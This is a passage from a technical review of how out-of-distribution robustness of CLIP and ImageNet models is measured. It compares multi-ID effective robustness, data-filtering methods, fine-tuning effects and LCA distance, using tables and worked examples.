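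To test whether captions from 463,622 pictures were too few for language to help, the researchers started training from OpenAI's text encoder, which had learned from 400 million image-text pairs. ImageNet accuracy rose to 35.6%, or 38.3% with the text encoder frozen, but effective robustness did not improve.

The result about language still holds after the correction, because all these models learned from the same images. The result about data is weaker. It rested partly on ruling out other explanations for why CLIP models lay so far above the ImageNet line. With the plane, the YFCC models' average lead over ImageNet models is only 0.7 points, so there is much less to explain. Training data still has a large effect on OOD accuracy, but most of that effect also appears in accuracy on the matching ID test set.

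### Six web sources

Nguyen and colleagues compared six web sources using the same image encoder, a ResNet-50. For each source, they varied the amount of data and the number of passes over it, which gave a line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on each shifted test set.

| Dataset | Origin | Pairs (millions) | Shifted sets on which it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 | none |
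| LAION | web pages | 15.5 | ImageNet-R |
| CC-12M | web pages | 9.6 | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | Reddit | 11.9 | ObjectNet |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 | none |
| Shutterstock | stock photographs and drawings | 15.5 | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |

On ImageNet-V2, all six sources gave practically the same line. On the other sets the order changed from one set to the next.

The finding that no source is best everywhere probably still holds after the correction. A source's distance from ImageNet is the same for every shifted test set, so it should raise or lower the source's results in much the same way on all of them. That distance cannot easily explain why RedCaps leads on photographs with odd backgrounds and Shutterstock leads on sketches. The order on any single shifted set is less certain, because a source could lead there by a few points just by being further from ImageNet.

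The six web sources share a line on ImageNet-V2, which suggests that they don't differ greatly in their distance from ImageNet. In Shi and colleagues' single-ID comparison, ImageNet models lay about 3 points below the YFCC models on that set, and the gap vanished when the plane was fitted instead. Large differences in distance from ImageNet should therefore give the web sources different lines. But a one-point difference would be hard to see in a plot, and the distortion may be larger on the other sets, since the YFCC models' single-ID lead was twice as large on ImageNet-R.

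The corrected results do not settle which web source is better either, because Shi and colleagues never paired YFCC with LAION. Ranking these two sources would require a pool of YFCC models, LAION models and models trained on mixtures of the two, with a YFCC test set and a LAION test set as the ID test sets. ImageNet would no longer be an ID test set, so it could serve as one of the shifted sets. The drawback is that fewer classes would be available. The YFCC test set has 451 classes and the LAION test set has 408, and they would share only about 184 if the two selections were unrelated. The true overlap is probably larger, because both selections favour common objects with unambiguous names.

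Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether mixing sources combines their strengths. Models trained on 7.5 million YFCC pairs and 7.5 million LAION pairs followed a line between the two sources' lines, and using all 30 million pairs left the line nearly unchanged. A mixture of all six sources, with 2.7 million pairs from each, was less robust on every shifted set than the best single source for that set.

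The researchers also ran an experiment that took less compute, training one model on each source and averaging the two models' outputs. The accuracy of these ensembles fell on the line of a model trained on the mixture. The same was true when they combined a YFCC–LAION model with a CC-12M model.

### How distance from ImageNet enters the slope

Nguyen and colleagues supported these findings with a mathematical model, which also shows how the bias arises. As in the Gaussian example from Miller and colleagues, images scatter around a centre, θ for one class and −θ for the other. Each test set has its own centre, θ_ID or θ_OOD. The similarity of two centres is the cosine of the angle between them, cos(a, b), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

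A linear classifier trained on data with centre θ then has approximately these accuracies:

probit(ID accuracy) = K · ρ_ID · cos(θ_ID, θ)

probit(OOD accuracy) = K · ρ_OOD · cos(θ_OOD, θ)

Here ρ_ID and ρ_OOD are larger for easier test sets, with less noise relative to the signal. K depends on the model: it grows with the number of training examples and shrinks with the noise in the data and the training method. Dividing one equation by the other removes K, so all models trained on the same source lie on one line through the point of random guessing, with slope

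slope = ρ_OOD · cos(θ_OOD, θ) / (ρ_ID · cos(θ_ID, θ)).

Nguyen and colleagues call a source more robust if this slope is closer to 1, assuming that models do worse on the OOD set. But the slope's denominator contains the similarity between the training data and the ID test set, so a source less like ImageNet has a higher slope even if it is no better for the OOD set.

Suppose sources P and Q both have a cosine of 0.6 with the OOD set, but P has a cosine of 0.9 with ImageNet and Q has 0.7. With K = 1.5 and both ρ equal to 1, models trained on either source score 81.6% on the OOD set. On ImageNet, models trained on P score 91.1% and models trained on Q score 85.3%. P's slope is 0.67 and Q's is 0.86, so Q counts as more robust, although its models are worse on ImageNet and no better on the OOD set.

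The same equations show how the plane's weights can account for a real difference between two sources. Suppose we train models on two sources and their mixtures, and each source has a matching ID test set. The centre of any mixture is a weighted sum of the two sources' centres. On the probit scale, a model's accuracy on every test set is then a linear function of the same two numbers, the mixture weights multiplied by the model's K. The two ID accuracies are enough to recover these numbers, which determine the OOD accuracy.

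Every model in such a pool therefore lies exactly on one plane and has a multi-ID effective robustness of zero, however much the two sources differ. Real images do not follow this theoretical model exactly. A third source generally lies off the plane, so fitting the plane on some sources and testing its predictions on others is more informative.

### What a filter does to the training data

A ranking of web data sources is partly a ranking of filters, because some sources were filtered when they were built. LAION used CLIP to filter image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and OpenAI used hand-written rules to select YFCC-15M from a larger collection. Nguyen and colleagues note that each filtering step cut the data by a factor of seven to eight, and that its effect on robustness is not well understood.

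The LAION filter drops an image-text pair if the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the text is below 0.3. This removes images whose text is unrelated to them, but it also favours the kinds of images and captions that CLIP handles well. The filtered dataset has a different mix of images than the unfiltered pool, so it is a new training source with its own in-distribution data.

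The mathematical model also covers filters that use an existing model, with direction θ_pre, to score each example. An example with a higher score is at least as likely to be kept as one with a lower score. Because the noise is the same in every direction, filtering shifts the average example only along θ_pre, from θ_train in the raw data to θ_train + c · θ_pre in the filtered data, where c is positive.

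This is the centre we would get by mixing the raw data with data centred on θ_pre. The slope of a mixture always lies between the slopes of its parts, so if the filtering model's slope is at most 1 and higher than that of a model trained on the raw pool, filtering raises the slope, but never above the filtering model's.

Nguyen and colleagues say that this does not fully justify LAION's procedure, because one would still have to show that OpenAI's CLIP has a higher slope than a model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl data. The problem with P and Q also applies to the theorem. A filter can raise the slope by moving the data away from ImageNet, so higher effective robustness on the ImageNet axis does not imply higher accuracy on shifted pictures.

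### Data Filtering Networks on DataComp

*Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) studied filters on DataComp, a benchmark that fixes almost everything except the data. DataComp offers pools of raw image-text pairs from Common Crawl, including medium (128 million pairs), large (1.28 billion) and xlarge (12.8 billion). Participants choose which pairs to keep, train a CLIP model of a set size with a set amount of compute, and test it on 38 tasks, which include ImageNet and its shifted versions.

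They first found that a good classifier is not necessarily a good filter. They filtered the medium pool with CLIP models of very different ImageNet accuracy, and the filtering model's accuracy did not correlate with that of the models trained on the filtered data. The quality of the filter's own training data mattered far more. When they replaced even a small part of its 10 million clean pairs with unfiltered ones, the filter became only slightly better than no filter. These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns the filtering model's slope, not its accuracy.

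A simpler filter shows how selecting data can favour one test set. The researchers trained a ResNet-34 to tell ImageNet pictures from raw web pictures and kept the web pictures that looked most like ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy rose from 17.6% without a filter to 24.2%, while the average over the 38 tasks rose from 25.8% to 29.2%. A filter of the same kind, trained to recognise CC-12M pictures, raised ImageNet accuracy to only 20.3% and left the average unchanged.

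Their best filter was a CLIP model trained on 357 million pairs with human-checked captions, then fine-tuned on ImageNet and two captioning datasets. They used it to select the top 15% of pairs in the xlarge pool and named the resulting dataset DFN-2B.

To isolate the effect of ImageNet at the large scale, the researchers compared a filter without ImageNet fine-tuning, the same filter after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and the original filter with ImageNet added to the data it selected.

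| Test set | Filter without ImageNet | Filter fine-tuned on ImageNet | ImageNet added to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.4% | 67.8% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 54.7% | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| ObjectNet | 51.1% | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 51.0% | 53.6% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 72.4% | 74.3% | 70.3% |

Adding ImageNet directly to the training data produced the usual pattern of large gains on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 and almost none elsewhere. Fine-tuning the filter improved accuracy on every test set. Fang, Jose and colleagues explain that fine-tuning makes the filter select data similar to the fine-tuning set, while the web pool keeps the selection diverse.

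Fine-tuning the filter raised the ImageNet logit by 0.24 and the ImageNet-V2 logit by 0.19, but the logits on the other three sets by only about 0.10. Under any baseline with a slope above about 0.45, fine-tuning therefore lowered the models' effective robustness on those three sets, although their accuracy rose on all of them. Part of that apparent loss must come from the ImageNet-like pictures that the filter selected, which gave the models an advantage on ImageNet. A second ID test set is needed to measure how large that part is.

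DataComp's own baseline dataset, DC-1B, combines a CLIP filter with a step that selects pictures by their similarity to ImageNet, so it has some of the same advantage. These are the two datasets' scores on ImageNet and on the average of its shifted versions:

| Scale | Dataset | ImageNet | Shifted sets | logit(ImageNet) | logit(shifted sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | DC-1B | 29.7% | 23.9% | −0.86 | −1.16 |
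| medium | DFN-2B | 37.1% | 29.8% | −0.53 | −0.86 |
| large | DC-1B | 63.1% | 50.8% | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| large | DFN-2B | 67.8% | 54.0% | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| xlarge | DC-1B | 79.2% | 67.9% | 1.34 | 0.75 |
| xlarge | DFN-2B | 81.4% | 68.8% | 1.48 | 0.79 |

At the medium scale, switching from DC-1B to DFN-2B raises the ImageNet logit by 0.33 and the shifted logit by 0.30, so DFN-2B is more robust only if the baseline slope is below 0.90. Judging by the DC-1B rows, the slope is about 0.85 between the medium and large scales and 0.90 between the large and xlarge scales. Relative to the line through these rows, DFN-2B is 0.4 points above at the medium scale, 1.4 below at large and 1.8 below at xlarge.

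That line has only three points, from networks of three sizes, and it has to be extrapolated to reach the last DFN-2B model. The differences are too small to rank the filters, and their sign depends on the scale. It is much clearer that DFN-2B has higher accuracy on the shifted sets at every scale.

Computing multi-ID effective robustness requires accuracy on held-out images from each filtered dataset, and the benchmark does not measure this for any of the filtered datasets. The comparison also has only one model per dataset and scale, which is too few to fit a plane, and no models trained on mixtures of the two datasets. The shifted score is an average over several test sets, in which Fang, Jose and colleagues include ImageNet-A, whose accuracy trend has a knee.

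### Filters that learn from the downstream task

*Filter Like You Test* (Shechter and Carmon, 2025) extends the idea of a fine-tuned filter by training a scoring model, FLYT, to predict how useful each pair will be for training. At each step, FLYT weights a batch of web pairs and a CLIP model trains on the weighted batch. The updated CLIP model is then tested on labelled data such as ImageNet's training set. The error signal passes back through the update to FLYT, which learns to favour pairs that reduce the error.

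A second version, M-FLYT, learns to combine the scores of 12 existing filters. To build the final dataset, the researchers used soft cap sampling (SCS) instead of keeping the top 20% of pairs. SCS draws high-scoring pairs more often and lowers a pair's score each time it draws that pair. In their best dataset, a single pair could appear up to 56 times during training.

The comparison of these filters used the 119 million pairs from DataComp's medium pool that could still be downloaded. HYPE and NegCLIPLoss are earlier filters that adjust the usual CLIP score in different ways.

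| Filter | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| NegCLIPLoss | 33.3% | 27.3% |
| Data filtering network | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| HYPE, data filtering network and NegCLIPLoss combined | 38.1% | 31.0% |
| FLYT | 31.6% | 25.1% |
| M-FLYT | 35.9% | 29.4% |
| M-FLYT with SCS | 40.1% | 31.1% |

M-FLYT with SCS beats the best earlier combination by 2.0 points on ImageNet and by 0.1 on the shifted sets. SCS, the new sampling method, adds 4.2 points on ImageNet and 1.7 on the shifted sets to M-FLYT alone. With a slope of 0.85, the ImageNet gain predicts a shifted score of about 32.6%, so effective robustness fell by about 1.5 points. Accuracy on retrieval tasks, where a model matches pictures with captions, also fell, from 31.0% to 29.2%.

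One explanation is that heavy repetition of high-scoring pairs makes the training data more like the labelled data the filter learned from. If so, part of the loss in effective robustness again reflects an advantage on ImageNet from training on similar data. Another is that training on the same pairs dozens of times actually makes a model less robust. The main comparison reports results on ImageNet, its shifted versions, retrieval and other standard tasks, but not accuracy on held-out filtered data, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

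### A protocol for comparing two filters

To find out which filter produces the most accurate model for a given budget, one can simply compare raw accuracies at a fixed amount of compute, as DataComp does. The claim that one filter makes models more robust needs more work:

1. Fix the raw pool, the network, the training recipe and the number of passes over the data, so that only the selected pairs differ.
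2. Build an ID test set for each filter. DataComp's pools are nested, so a comparison at the medium scale can apply both filters to pairs outside the medium pool and label the accepted pictures from their captions. Remove copies of these pictures from the training data.
3. Train models on 5% to 100% of each filtered dataset, and on mixtures of the two. With the seven data amounts and four mixing ratios that Shi and colleagues used for ImageNet and the web datasets, one network needs 42 runs, which cost about as much as 15 full runs.
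4. Fit a separate plane for each shifted set, on the classes that all test sets share, and leave out ImageNet-A. If either filter learned from ImageNet, check whether ImageNet accuracy improves the fit as a third ID accuracy.
5. Test each plane on models that took no part in the fit, such as models trained on unfiltered pairs or on data from a third filter. A plane that misses these by several points cannot support a claim about a difference of one or two.
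6. Report the raw OOD accuracies, the plane's weights and its errors together with the multi-ID effective robustness, and repeat the fit on random subsets of the models.

Ensembles could replace the mixtures in step 3 and reduce the 42 runs to 14, if the averaged outputs of two models follow the same trend as a model trained on the mixture. Nguyen and colleagues showed that they do for lines with ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, so this should first be checked on the new ID test sets with a few real mixtures.

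If two filters are similar, they accept many of the same images, so the two ID test sets may overlap heavily and make the plane's weights unstable. The two training sets are then also nearly alike, so a single test set drawn from images that both filters accept is enough.

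## Scoring models that were fine-tuned, merged or trained on undisclosed data

Outsiders cannot build a matching ID test set for a model whose training data is private, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. Models fine-tuned on a second dataset, or merged by averaging two models' weights, pose a similar problem because no single dataset produced them.

### Models that took no part in the fit

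Shi and colleagues tested their planes on eight groups of models left out of the fit. They downloaded four of these groups: two of CLIP models from OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP, and the CLIP and SLIP models of Mu and colleagues. SLIP trains on captions as CLIP does, and also trains the image encoder to match two altered copies of the same picture to each other.

For the other four groups, the researchers started from their own CLIP models and fine-tuned them, that is, continued training them, on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. They also applied WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, here in equal parts. The table gives effective robustness in percentage points.

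| Models | Web source | Single-ID average | Multi-ID average | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | YFCC | 5.98 | 1.26 | −0.33 | 3.12 | 2.49 | −0.22 |
| OpenCLIP | LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 | 0.38 | 7.49 | −1.31 | −1.35 |
| CLIP (Mu) | YFCC | 5.35 | −1.34 | −0.83 | −1.86 | −4.16 | 1.49 |
| SLIP | YFCC | 10.56 | 3.19 | −0.12 | 5.75 | 2.11 | 5.02 |
| Fine-tuned | YFCC | −0.99 | −0.25 | 0.77 | −1.82 | 3.16 | −3.11 |
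| Fine-tuned | LAION | −1.29 | 2.01 | 0.51 | 2.27 | 7.50 | −2.26 |
| WiSE-FT | YFCC | 3.30 | 1.63 | 1.05 | 1.76 | 4.41 | −0.68 |
| WiSE-FT | LAION | 8.29 | 4.68 | 0.81 | 7.40 | 10.21 | 0.31 |

The last four columns are multi-ID scores on the individual OOD sets.

OpenCLIP's LAION models are the hardest case for the plane because they are transformers trained on LAION-400M, which has nearly 27 times as many pairs as any LAION model in the pool was trained on, so the plane has to extrapolate. It still fits well on ImageNet-Sketch, where the models lie 38.92 points above the line but only 1.31 below the plane. On ImageNet-R, however, a residual of 7.49 points remains, far larger than the average of 1.30. The surface may bend for models this accurate, training on 400 million pairs may make a model more robust to paintings and sculptures, or the web data may contain many pictures like those in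 ImageNet-R. Training one network on 30, 60 and 120 million pairs would help, because the choice of network could not explain a residual that grows steadily with the data.

These LAION scores probably come from very few training runs. They vary by at most 0.23 points between models, while the standard deviations within the pool's LAION group range from 0.57 to 1.98. The checkpoints listed in *LCA-on-the-Line* include OpenCLIP's LAION-400M models saved after 31 and 32 passes over the data, which would score almost the same.

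The YFCC rows show roughly how much a score can change when the data stays the same. OpenCLIP's models and those of Mu and colleagues were both trained on YFCC-15M, yet their multi-ID scores differ by 5.0 points on ImageNet-R and 6.7 on ImageNet-Sketch, probably because their networks and training recipes differ. When two models come from different laboratories, a gap of a few points on one of these test sets is therefore weak evidence that their data or methods differ in robustness.

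### Fine-tuned models

A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet has trained on both a web source and ImageNet, so both ID test sets match part of its training data. The models in the pool that were trained on mixtures also trained on both sources, but at the same time, whereas a network that trains on one dataset and then another partly forgets the first.

A model's multi-ID score can rise when fine-tuning makes it forget some of what it learned in pre-training. Suppose the weights in a plane are 0.2 for ImageNet accuracy and 0.8 for LAION accuracy, with b = 0. A CLIP model with 30% on ImageNet and 50% on LAION has a predicted OOD accuracy of 45.8%. After fine-tuning, it scores 65% on ImageNet and 35% on LAION, so the prediction falls to 40.8%. If its actual OOD accuracy falls from 45.8% to 44%, its effective robustness rises from zero to 3.2 points, even though it has become less accurate on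 the shifted data.

Something similar may explain why the average effective robustness of the fine-tuned LAION models rises from −1.29 with the line to 2.01 with the plane. On ImageNet-Sketch, the plane predicts their accuracy less well than the line does, with a mean absolute error of 7.50 points against 4.78. Shi and colleagues draw no conclusion about SLIP and WiSE-FT because of doubts about the training distribution, but they do draw one about plain fine-tuning. Given the plane's large error on ImageNet-Sketch, the same caution seems right for plain fine-tuning.

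The score also depends on when fine-tuning stops. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022) measured single-ID effective robustness after every pass over the fine-tuning data. Their models were pre-trained on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, or JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. During fine-tuning, effective robustness rose, peaked and then declined. Models trained from random weights never rose significantly above the baseline. By the time the largest model pre-trained on JFT had converged on ImageNet, it had lost its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

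Effective robustness can vanish while a model improves on both test sets. The 2021 version of the paper gives this fitted line:

logit(ImageNet-V2 accuracy) = 0.9225 · logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896.

Suppose a model has 60% accuracy on ImageNet and 50% on ImageNet-V2 midway through fine-tuning. The line predicts 47.1% on ImageNet-V2, so the model's effective robustness is 2.9 points. By the end of fine-tuning, its accuracies are 76% and 64%. The line now predicts 64.0%, so its effective robustness is zero.

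The mismatch between training data and ID test set probably accounts for much of this. Fine-tuning a JFT-pretrained model on ImageNet gives it the advantage of having trained on data like the ID test set, which it lacked before. Andreassen and colleagues also tested a JFT model without any ImageNet training, by mapping JFT's classes to ImageNet's. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower than zero-shot CLIP's, but its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was the same. They concluded that zero-shot evaluation plays a significant role in CLIP's high score. Because the JFT model learned from class labels, the result is also further evidence against language as the cause.

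Other results point to a real difference between pretrained models and ordinary ones. A JFT model at its peak correctly classified 10% (237) of the ImageNet test images that every baseline model got wrong, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8% of them right. These images make up 4.8% of the test set. Getting them right is not the same as being robust, but it isn't an artefact of the baseline either.

Andreassen and colleagues tried to preserve the robustness by reducing forgetting. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 69% to 39% on ImageNet. Mixing some ImageNet images into the fine-tuning kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but it retained no more effective robustness. On a plane with a positive weight for ImageNet accuracy, the model with the higher ImageNet accuracy would get the lower score, because its predicted OOD accuracy would be higher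 and its actual OOD accuracy about the same.

Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning gives higher raw OOD accuracy than the usual alternative, linear probing, which trains only a new last layer. *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* compares the two on ten shifted datasets. Fine-tuning has 2% higher ID accuracy on average, but can have lower OOD accuracy when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports an average OOD accuracy across six training domains of 73% for full fine-tuning and 61% for linear probing, the lowest of seven strategies. OOD accuracy in that study declined only slightly after convergence.

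Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* that large pretraining datasets do not always guarantee robustness after fine-tuning. A single score for "the fine-tuned model" is therefore not very informative. Researchers should report accuracy on both ID sets and on the OOD sets at several points during fine-tuning, starting with the original model.

### SLIP and averaged weights

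Shi and colleagues designed their method for training that does not alter the data much beyond basic augmentation, such as random cropping. SLIP may alter the data more, because its second objective introduces different training images. If the altered images amount to a new source, a YFCC test set no longer fully represents SLIP's training data, and that mismatch could explain SLIP's 3.19 points.

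Mu and colleagues also trained ordinary CLIP models on YFCC-15M, which helps narrow this down. SLIP leads them by 5.2 points on average with the line and by 4.5 with the plane. Both groups trained on the same pictures and captions, so the plane has little mismatch to correct, and most of SLIP's lead remains. The lead is 7.6 points on ImageNet-R but 0.7 on ImageNet-V2, and SLIP's own scores on ImageNet-R have a standard deviation of 4.77. SLIP seems to raise OOD accuracy beyond what the two ID accuracies predict, but no ID test set can show whether the objective or the altered pictures are responsible.

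WiSE-FT raises a stranger problem. For each weight in the network, it takes

merged weight = (1 − α) · original weight + α · fine-tuned weight,

with α = 0.5 in these tests. No training run produced the merged model. One could say that it inherits the data of both its parents, which here are a web source and ImageNet, but nothing fixes how much each contributes. Shi and colleagues call its training distribution unclear for this reason, and they extend the doubt to Model Soups, a related method that also averages weights.

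The LAION models in the pool have a mean multi-ID score of 0.00, the fine-tuned ones 2.01 and the merged ones 4.68. The merged models therefore lie further above the plane on average than either parent group, which is hard to attribute to training data that all of them share. Andreassen and colleagues likewise describe WiSE-FT, which appeared after their experiments, as a way to get high effective robustness along with high ID and OOD accuracy, but note that it works only for CLIP-style models so far.

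The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Nearly all of the 4.68 points come from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where the scores are 7.40 and 10.21. A merged model may do well on both ImageNet and LAION, which is probably rare in the pool, so the plane could be wrong by several points. The merged models average only 1.63 with YFCC as the web source.

For SLIP and WiSE-FT, relative robustness is the safer measure because it needs no ID test set. It shows whether accuracy under distribution shift improved, but not whether the gain exceeds what higher ID accuracy would bring.

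### Scoring the severity of mistakes

*LCA-on-the-Line* measures the severity of a model's mistakes. The measure needs only ImageNet, so it also works for models with undisclosed training data. LCA stands for lowest common ancestor, the smallest group in a hierarchy (here WordNet) that contains two classes.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on ImageNet's held-out pictures and keep those it gets wrong.
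2. For each one, find the lowest common ancestor of the right class y and the predicted class ŷ.
3. Calculate the distance between the two classes from the formula below.
4. Average the distances over all the wrong answers.
5. Repeat this for many models, and fit a line that predicts OOD accuracy from the average distance.

The distance is

D(ŷ, y) = I(y) − I(N(y, ŷ)), with I(node) = −log₂ p(node).

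Here N(y, ŷ) is the lowest common ancestor of y and ŷ, and p(node) is the share of all classes under a node. The more classes the ancestor covers, the smaller its I and the greater the distance. With 1,000 classes, the maximum distance is log₂ 1000, or about 10.

For example, a hierarchy might have eight classes: four animals (tabby cat, Persian cat, beagle, husky) and four vehicles (school bus, taxi, canoe, ferry). Each class has p = 1/8, so I = 3. The group "cats" has p = 2/8 and I = 2, "animals" has p = 4/8 and I = 1, and the whole hierarchy has I = 0. For a picture of a tabby cat, the answer "Persian cat" has a distance of 1, "beagle" 2 and "school bus" 3.

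Suppose two models each get ten such pictures wrong. Model A answers with the other cat six times, a dog three times and a vehicle once, for an average of 1.5. Model B answers with the other cat twice, a dog three times and a vehicle five times, for an average of 2.3. The models have the same accuracy, but A scores better on the measure.

The reasoning is that features shared by related classes, such as an ostrich's long neck and legs, also appear in sketches and paintings. A model that relies on them will confuse an ostrich with a crane, while one that relies on the grass in the background may answer "lion" and will fail when the background changes. The paper illustrates this with simulated data in which one feature follows the hierarchy and a stronger one does not. The classifier that used the stronger feature made fewer ID errors than the one that used the hierarchical feature (14% against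 33%) but more OOD errors (75% against 32%), and its LCA distance was twice as large. The simulation assigns the transferable feature to the hierarchy by design, so it does not test the hypothesis.

The test on real models covered the paper's 36 vision models and 39 vision-language models (those trained with text). The table gives the R² between each ImageNet measure and OOD accuracy, for all 75 models together and for each kind separately.

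| OOD set | All 75: accuracy | All 75: LCA | Vision: accuracy | Vision: LCA | Vision-language: accuracy | Vision-language: LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.962 | 0.339 | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.996 | 0.956 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.075 | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.798 | 0.860 | 0.850 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.020 | 0.779 | 0.801 | 0.768 | 0.851 | 0.867 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.009 | 0.704 | 0.523 | 0.549 | 0.578 | 0.691 |
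| ObjectNet | 0.273 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.908 | 0.945 | 0.936 |

Plain accuracy clearly works better than LCA distance on ImageNet-V2. According to the paper, the advantage that ImageNet models have on ImageNet carries over to ImageNet-V2 because the two sets are so similar. LCA distance seems to reflect this advantage much less than accuracy does, which helps on sketches but hurts on ImageNet-V2.

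Within one family of models, accuracy predicts OOD accuracy about as well as LCA distance does on most sets. The two ImageNet measures also nearly determine each other, with an R² of 0.973 for the vision models and 0.938 for the vision-language models. Across all 75 models, that R² drops to 0.174. The gain from LCA distance therefore comes almost entirely from putting the two families on one line. Doing so on four OOD sets with the same measure is a real achievement, but the evidence is closer to two clusters of models than to 75 separate cases.

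The list also has fewer than 39 independent vision-language models. OpenAI's ResNet-50, for example, appears three times, once from the original CLIP release and twice through OpenCLIP. At most 28 models remain after removing such repeats and counting a model's checkpoints after 31 and 32 passes through the training data as one.

The predictions are also coarse. The mean absolute error is 0.048 on ObjectNet, between 0.093 and 0.114 on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and 0.162 on ImageNet-V2, where predicting from plain accuracy gives an error of 0.040. Read as accuracies, these are errors of 5 to 16 points, though the conversion may not be exact because the paper rescales its measures before fitting. The plane's errors on its own pools were 0.5 to 2.4 points. LCA distance can roughly predict how well a model will do on sketches, but it can't show whether one model is two points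 more robust than another.

Some evidence suggests that the link is more than a correlation. The researchers retrained the last layer of six networks with an extra loss that favours answers close to the right class in WordNet, and averaged the result with an ordinary last layer. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points, while ImageNet-R accuracy rose by 1.0 to 6.0 points. Averaging without the extra loss raised ImageNet-R accuracy by at most 0.8 points. But the paper points out that a model built to always choose the wrong class nearest to the right one would have a very low LCA distance and zero accuracy. LCA distance is therefore informative only about models that nobody has tuned to lower it.

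### Choosing between the two

| | Multi-ID effective robustness | LCA distance |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A labelled test set from each training source | ImageNet's test set and a class hierarchy |
| Undisclosed training data | Not directly applicable | Applicable |
| Models behind the baseline | 103 to 148, most of them newly trained | 75, all downloaded |
| R² on ImageNet-V2 | 0.999 | 0.339 |
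| R² on ObjectNet | 0.906 to 0.936 | 0.915 |

Shi and colleagues trained their models on groups of 16 or 32 of Google's TPU chips, while *LCA-on-the-Line* reports using a single consumer graphics card. The need for a class hierarchy is a minor obstacle, because one can be built by clustering a trained model's image features. Across 75 hierarchies built this way, the measure's correlation with OOD accuracy averaged 0.930 on ObjectNet (0.956 with WordNet) and 0.712 on ImageNet-R (0.883 with WordNet). According to the paper, the measure will probably separate models less well on datasets with few classes, such as CIFAR-10.

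The two measures also support different claims. Multi-ID scores near zero suggest that the apparent robustness of web-trained models was mostly a product of the ImageNet test set. *LCA-on-the-Line* accepts that vision-language models generalise better to strongly shifted images and attributes this to their milder mistakes. Both claims can be true, because the multi-ID measure compares models at equal ID accuracy on all sources, while LCA distance compares them at equal severity of mistakes on ImageNet. But a low LCA distance does not show which dataset or method made a model robust, which is what data curators usually want to know.

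For a model with undisclosed training data, one can also compute multi-ID scores with several plausible web test sets, such as those from YFCC and LAION, and check whether its rank against other models holds. None of these sets exactly matches the model's training data, so agreement between them is only modest support for the ranking. If the rank changes with the choice of test set, one can fairly report only the raw OOD accuracies.

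## Checking that the shifted test sets are still out-of-distribution

Each ID test set in the multi-ID measure is in-distribution for only some of the models. Shi and colleagues justify this by assuming that the training sources are closer to each other than to the OOD sets. In their example, the ordinary pictures in ImageNet, YFCC and LAION are relatively close to each other, and the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch are far from all three.

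But the web also contains many drawings, and LAION's creators did not select pictures by style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* estimates that renditions make up 8% to 14% of a de-duplicated LAION-400M, compared with 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet. At these rates, LAION-15M contains 1.2 to 2.1 million renditions and ImageNet contains 5,000 to 15,000. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the usual OOD sets may be less out-of-distribution for web-trained models than for ordinary classifiers.

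### What a score near zero can mean

In the comparison of ImageNet and LAION models, adding LAION accuracy to the baseline greatly improved the fit on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. It also removed the LAION models' lead of 16 to 19 points. This result has two possible explanations.

The LAION models' lead on sketches may come from using ImageNet as the ID test set, a bias that accounting for LAION accuracy corrects. If so, these models do about as well on sketches as their general ability would suggest.

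Alternatively, LAION models may be better at sketches because they trained on more than a million renditions. LAION accuracy is high relative to ImageNet accuracy mainly for these models, so a plane that includes LAION accuracy can predict their high accuracy on sketches. Their multi-ID score could then be near zero despite a real advantage, although that advantage would come from familiarity with sketches rather than from coping with unfamiliar pictures.

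Training a model only on LAION's photographs would distinguish the two explanations. On ImageNet-Sketch, this model should lie close to the plane if the lead came from the choice of ID test set, and far below it if the lead came from training on renditions. Shi and colleagues did not train such a model, but other researchers have retrained CLIP on edited versions of LAION.

### Removing the pictures most like the test set

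In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first looked for test pictures with near duplicates in the training data. They used a CLIP image encoder to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and counted two pictures as near duplicates if the distance between their lists was below 0.05.

| Test set | Pictures | With near duplicates in ImageNet's training set | With near duplicates in LAION-400M |
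|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (held-out) | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 10 | 24 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

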